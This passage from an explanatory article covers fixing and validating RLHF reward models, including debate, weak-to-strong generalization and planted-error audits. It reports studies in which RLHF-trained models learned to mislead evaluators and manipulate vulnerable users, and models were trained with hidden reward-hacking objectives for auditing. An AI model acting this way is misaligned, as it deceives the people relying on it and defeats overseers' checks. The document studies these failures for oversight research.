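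Surprisingly, a reward model can improve from its own labels. Huang's team found that hidden states were more alike for responses that people had judged the same way than for responses they had judged differently, so the hidden states may carry information about quality that the reward model lacked. But the labels still come from the reward model's ranking. If it scores invented sums highly, the summary with the invented sum becomes the preferred answer in each new pair, and the update strengthens the mistake. The accuracy test also used a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't show how well the reward model ranked the policy's outputs late in training. R2M may suit a newspaper whose reward model is roughly right but becomes less accurate as the policy changes. It can't replace human labels when the reward model rewards the wrong feature or readers want something new.

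### Choosing which comparisons to label

Whenever a repair needs new labels, developers have to choose which pairs people will compare. They can choose pairs at random or choose the ones the reward model seems likely to learn most from.

An ensemble can help find such pairs. Suppose five reward models each predict a 50% chance that readers will prefer summary A to B. Since they all predict a toss-up, one more label will do little to improve them. For summaries C and D, they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is again 50%, but at least some of the models must be wrong, and a label will help show which.

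Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this idea at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their 9-billion-parameter policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small scoring networks predicts the outcome of comparing each pair of responses, and the program requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. The additional networks increase the model's size by less than 5%. The program updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

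With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. But ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses and fitted the reward model once, so the tenfold saving in labels comes from both constant updating and choosing pairs by uncertainty. The team also tested constant updating without choosing pairs this way, and a periodic method that kept all the data and restarted both models after every 25,600 labels. Both did much better than ordinary RLHF. The team extrapolated that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million labels. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of humans and also judged the final policies.

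In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models and chose pairs for an AI judge to label, favouring those in which one response might be much better than the other. This worked better than choosing pairs by uncertainty alone, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

Other results are much less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one uncertainty-based method for choosing pairs during DPO training and found almost no improvement in win rates over random choice, although each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. The method did sometimes prevent a severe loss of general ability in the weakest model tested. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used labels from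 real crowd workers in simulated control tasks, and none of its methods did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones.

Simulated labellers follow one consistent standard, even when the simulation adds random errors. Real people may disagree about or misread the same pairs that a reward model is uncertain about, which makes each label less informative. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement will also miss outputs that all the ensemble's members overrate. Uncertainty-based selection is therefore easiest to justify in a large project where labels are expensive and the labelling standard is fairly consistent.

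The newspaper should choose most of its pairs at random from current summaries and perhaps add some on which its reward models disagree. It needs the random pairs to measure agreement, because the disputed pairs will be harder than average. A stronger AI judge can also handle some doubtful pairs where it is reliable. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends doubtful pairs to a stronger judge during training and uses the verdicts to update the policy directly.

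### Matching the repair to the fault

| Diagnosis | Repair | Test on material not used for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Fix the instructions, collect repeat labels and refit, perhaps with an ensemble | Agreement with majority labels on new pairs |
| Unfamiliar outputs | Label the current policy's outputs, keep the valid old data, refit and restart the policy | Agreement with people on the retrained policy's outputs |
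| A wrongly favoured feature | Add comparisons in which the better output lacks the feature, or remove the part of the reward that favours it | Edited pairs on new topics, checking for overcorrection too |
| A stale standard | Relabel old pairs, or give old labels less weight | Prediction of the newest held-out judgements |
| A damaged policy | Restart from a sound earlier version and remove the habit from examples for imitation | How often the habit appears in new outputs, and whether other abilities have survived |

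The newspaper may need the corrections in more than one row of the table. If training has led the model to put invented sums in its summaries, the newspaper needs comparisons that penalise them, a refitted reward model, and a policy retrained from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared. If it uses a rubric and an AI judge, the editor can often correct the wording of a criterion without collecting new labels, but the policy will still need retraining. Rubric dropout may slow the exploitation of a faulty criterion, but it doesn't correct the criterion.

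Before refitting, the editor should set aside all the summaries of some meetings for testing.

Suppose the old reward model agreed with 64% of readers' choices on current summaries, and the refitted one agrees with 73% on summaries of meetings held out for testing. The repair has worked for the old policy's summaries. The newspaper trains a new policy, and readers compare 400 pairs of its summaries. If the reward model's agreement with readers on these pairs is only 65%, plus or minus about 5 points, and two readers agree with each other as often as before, the new policy is probably exploiting other weaknesses in the reward model. The newspaper then needs another round of correction, with these pairs added to the training data and a new set kept for testing.

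Readers should compare the old and new policies' summaries directly, without knowing which is which, since a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. The newspaper should also test abilities that the repair wasn't meant to change. In some of Oh's runs with a weak reward model, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that model, while its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by more than 10 points.

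## Checking a value model when people cannot reliably judge the outputs

Asking readers to compare summaries is useful only if they can tell which is better. Suppose the council publishes a 600-page actuarial valuation of its pension fund. One summary says the fund can pay its pensions for 40 years, and another says it will run short in 15. Readers can tell which summary is clearer, but neither they nor the reporter can tell which is right, and the newspaper can't afford an actuary for every summary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists benchmarking reward models for tasks like this among the problems that need new methods.

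### Errors that the model and the reference share

Comparing a value model with a reference can reveal an error only where the two disagree. Take 1,000 two-way comparisons in which the reference is wrong on 100, the model is wrong on 120, and they are both wrong on 90 of the same pairs:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 870 | 10 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 90 |

With only two options, the model and the reference always give the same answer when both are wrong. They therefore agree on the 870 pairs where both are right and the 90 where both are wrong, or 96% of pairs, but the model is right on only 88%.

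If a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the reference is wrong on 120, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 12 pairs. They will then disagree on about 196 pairs, the 88 where only the model is wrong and the 108 where only the reference is, so their agreement will be about 80%. A rise in agreement from 80% to 96% could therefore come entirely from the model learning the reference's mistakes, with no gain in accuracy.

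Suppose the newspaper now changes the model to match the reference wherever the two disagree. This fixes 30 of the model's errors and introduces 10 new ones. The model then agrees with the reference 100% of the time but is right only 90% of the time, and comparing it with this reference again cannot reveal the remaining errors.

Settling the 40 disagreements properly would be better, but it would still miss the 90 shared errors. It would show that the reference was right on 30 of the disagreements and the model on 10, so the reference is 2 points more accurate overall. The result would be the same if there were no shared errors and the reference were right 99% of the time and the model 97%. Agreement of 96% shows that the two accuracies are within 4 points of each other, but not how high either is.

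An actuary could find the shared errors by checking pairs on which the model and the reference agree. Both are wrong on 90 of those 960 pairs, so a random sample of 100 should contain about nine shared errors. Developers who want to save an expert's time often send her only the disputed pairs, so she sees none of these errors.

The model and the reference are likely to share errors when the model has learned from the same labellers who supply the reference, or when the same language model underlies both. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that correlated errors become a greater danger as training rewards depend less on independent evidence.

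### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

A theoretical obstacle would also remain even with unlimited labels. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, point out that a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns wants into choices. Observers see only the behaviour, and many different combinations of the two produce it.

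Say a labeller picks the confident summary A over the cautious summary B 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula explains this with a score difference of 1, but at least three stories fit:

| What she values | How she chooses | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1 | Usually picks what she values more | 73% |
| B is better by 1 | Usually picks what she values less | 73% |
| A and B are equally good | Has a habit of picking confident prose, worth 1 point to A | 73% |

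Observing more choices of the same kind can't show which of these explanations is right, because they all make the same predictions. Choosing the simplest explanation could favor a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations, including one in which the person values nothing, are almost as simple as any explanation can be. They argue that the true explanation is more complicated, since it has to include all the ways people make mistakes.

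The usual reply is to add assumptions. If we assume that people choose what they value more often than not, we can rule out the second row. To tell the first row from the third, we also need an assumption about when the habit operates. Suppose confident wording adds 1.0 to a summary's score when the labeller is in a hurry, but only 0.2 after an actuary has explained the valuation to her. If the explanation removes the habit without changing her preferences, then 0.2 of the original 1.0 reflects her preference for confident wording and the other 0.8 was a mistake.

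Such assumptions need not be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred preferences. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person produces an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under conditions the researchers consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

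The assumption is hard to apply in the pension case because it requires someone who can give a correct explanation. If the only available explanation comes from an AI system, the labeller may change her choice because she has learned something or because the system has persuaded her.

### Training on mistaken approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy trained on approval from people who can't check its work can get better at convincing them without getting better at its tasks. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems, both with known answers, and human evaluators had three to ten minutes per item. After RLHF, the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 on the programs.

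Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but later work found similar effects in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's statements follow what it internally treats as likely, on an index where 0 means they match and 1 means they are unrelated. In a simulated shop where the model advised customers, RLHF raised the index from 0.38 to nearly 1 and user satisfaction by 48%. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved normally with the rest.

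Only the known answers revealed the fault in Wen's experiment, and the pension summaries have none.

### Expert preferences as the reference

Proposals for AI safety research also have no answer key, because their worth often depends on how future AI systems will behave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements with one colleague and then revised their scores.

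A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least 2 points apart. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside that discussion were higher for the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The unfiltered judgements were much less reliable. Before discussion, agreement with other researchers was 53%, hardly better than chance. Discussion didn't improve this, with agreement across all confidence levels at 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion, but that figure rests on only 65 comparisons.

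Transcripts of the discussions explain part of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations that nobody could settle without doing the research, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

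Of the AI models Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts on 60% of pairs. The others scored within the range of chance. At its lowest reasoning effort setting, Fable 5 matched the experts on only 48% of pairs.

Some of the failures have an identifiable cause. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it matched only about four of the other 18. Models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

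The human figure also needs a qualification, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. In an exchange with readers about *TASTE*, a member of the team accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

If all the errors were independent, then by the earlier formula each expert would be right on about 87% of these pairs and Fable 5 on about 64%. But all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field. If most of them overrate a fashionable technique, some of the 77% agreement comes from that shared error, and a model that judged the technique correctly would lose points for it. TASTE can show that a model predicts these researchers' preferences, which would be enough to replace some of their feedback, but it can't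 show that the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that AI agents significantly reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents could test each idea against a score, but nobody can do that when deciding which failure matters most.

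### Tasks whose answers come out later

Some outputs that nobody can judge today can be checked later. The newspaper could have its model summarise pension valuations from 2010, let the reward model rank the summaries, and compare the rankings with what happened to the funds. This comparison doesn't use labellers' opinions, so their errors can't hide the reward model's errors.

However, the model must not have seen the outcome, and it may have seen anything published before its training ended. OpenAI's Bio-Probe avoids this problem by using unpublished results. According to the description quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 private results. With so few results, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of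 about 20 percentage points.

Expert opinion can be a poor guide to results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned system that could search the literature picked the more successful of two language processing research ideas 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. In TASTE, people did better than models. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but how a model compares with people may depend on whether their answers are checked against outcomes or opinions.

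In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the language model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The first reviews had overrated the AI-written proposals, and a reward model fitted to those reviews would have learned to overrate them too.

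A revealed answer can itself be a proxy. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which depends on fashion as well as merit. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and measures how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. Six models wrote over 90,000 proposals, which used the tasks and methods of each research community but rarely matched its concrete approaches. An excellent idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss, so *IdeaTaste* also included a blinded expert review. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst, which suggests that they were weak rather than overlooked. But the reviewers were judging how promising the proposals were, so they could have missed the same opportunities as other researchers.

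The editor can rely on such tests for the pension summaries only by assuming that a model that judges well when the answers eventually become known also judges well when they never do. Little evidence supports this. *TASTE* describes it as uncertain whether good judgement in checkable research carries over to research that is hard to check. A member of its team also doubts that improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark transfers easily to another, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger already. The newspaper can at least test whether accuracy carries over from shorter projections to longer ones. If its reward model ranks summaries correctly 85% of the time on one-year projections, 75% on five-year ones and 65% on ten-year ones, the newspaper shouldn't expect 85% on claims about the next 40 years.

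### Planted errors

Making an error is easier than finding one, so a stress test with altered facts still works when people can't reliably judge the outputs. A reporter who can't assess a valuation can copy a figure from it into a summary, change 40 years to 15 in a second version, and know that the second version is worse on that point. If the reward model scores the altered version lower in 40 of 50 cases, it detects 80% of the errors she planted.

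Planting errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors there are. Suppose an AI judge that lists errors finds 40 of 50 planted ones and 24 genuine ones in the same summaries. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the judge found 80% of the genuine errors too, so there are 30 and it missed six. But if it finds only 40% of the genuine errors, there are 60 and it missed 36. The planted errors alone can't show which estimate is right, because the judge finds 40 of 50 in both cases.

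Developers have tested whether auditors can find whole planted objectives. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Three of four teams who didn't know the objective discovered it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, failed. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. How easily auditors found a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model, so the results may not apply to faults that arise by accident, which may resemble none of the planted ones.

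The best evidence that a model trained on inserted errors can also find naturally occurring ones comes from computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and trained a model called CriticGPT to describe them. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That test needed someone who could recognise the bugs, and there may be nobody who can recognise a subtle misreading of an actuarial valuation.

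### Non-experts with AI help

An AI assistant may let people judge outputs that they couldn't judge alone. Researchers test this by giving non-experts an assistant and questions that experts can answer, and using the experts' answers only to mark the non-experts' answers. The newspaper could run this test on 50 valuations by asking readers to compare summaries with an assistant's help, then having an actuary mark their choices.

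In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore failing to use some of the models' correct answers, and their agreement with a model would have been weak evidence that it was right.

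The kind of help people get also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, studied people checking factual claims. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence. A newspaper could measure this reliance by having its assistant deliberately give some wrong advice. If readers choose correctly 90% of the time when the assistant is right and 30% when it is wrong, most of them are following its advice without checking it.

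Experts can check the judgements people make with an assistant's help, but only on questions the experts can answer themselves. On harder questions, where no expert could notice that the assistant was wrong, one has to assume that its help still improves people's judgement. One can test a similar step by having novices judge material that only graduates understand, then having graduates judge material that only specialists understand, and seeing whether the assistant keeps helping. Even if it does, doubt remains when the assistant and the reward model are built on the same language model, because the assistant might persuade people to accept the reward model's errors.

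### Debate between models

In debate, two AI models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. For the pension fund, the model arguing for 15 years might cite an assumption about investment returns on page 212, and its opponent could point out that page 340 replaces it. The judge can check those two pages without understanding the other 598.

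*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. The judges could have understood the stories but hadn't read them, so the result applies more directly to outputs that depend on material people haven't read than to outputs that require expertise they lack, such as actuarial mathematics.

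*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with judges who might resist the right answer. They assessed claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or advice from a single AI model. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but the improvement was smaller for the judges more likely to be wrong: 4.7% for sceptical judges, compared with 15.2% for those with mainstream beliefs. Debate may therefore be less effective at correcting a mistaken belief that labellers share than at correcting ignorance.

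The larger concern is that debate may become less reliable as debaters become more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* by having models of different strengths play oversight games. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. Developers could hardly rely on debate to check a value model if it fails about half the time.

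A dishonest debater can also present a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate, and a stronger judge wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which such arguments shouldn't win, provided that small errors in estimating the individual steps don't change the conclusion much. Testing whether real arguments about pensions or research proposals meet that condition requires cases in which somebody already knows who is right.

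### Weak supervisors and stronger models

The remaining approach accepts faulty labels and asks whether a capable model can do better than the people who trained it. A strong model may already represent the difference between a sound summary and a plausible one, in which case imperfect labels might be enough to bring that knowledge out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by letting a small language model play the part of the human labeller. They fitted the small model to correct labels, used its error-prone predictions to train a larger model, and measured the performance gap recovered:

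$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model is right 70% of the time, and the strong model would be right 78% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 86% when trained on correct ones, then the PGR is 8/16, or 50%.

The best method recovered much of the gap on standard language tasks, but in reward modelling, strong models trained to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers usually recovered only about 10%.

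AI agents have since found better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap on a preference task with small open models, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, but it brought no statistically significant improvement in production training with Claude Sonnet 4.

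The agents could also discard methods that failed, because a program with the correct labels scored each one. The newspaper has no such labels for its pension summaries, so the editor could not calculate either term needed to show whether the strong model had improved on its teachers or copied them.

Burns and colleagues were particularly worried about copying. A strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because its training data contain so much human writing. A model trained on labels from the reference that is wrong on 100 pairs in 1,000 might reproduce only 20 of those errors and add none of its own. It would be 98% accurate and agree with the labels 92% of the time. A model that reproduced all 100 errors would be 90% accurate and agree with the labels 100% of the time. Anyone who chose between the two models by agreement with the labels would choose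 the less accurate one.
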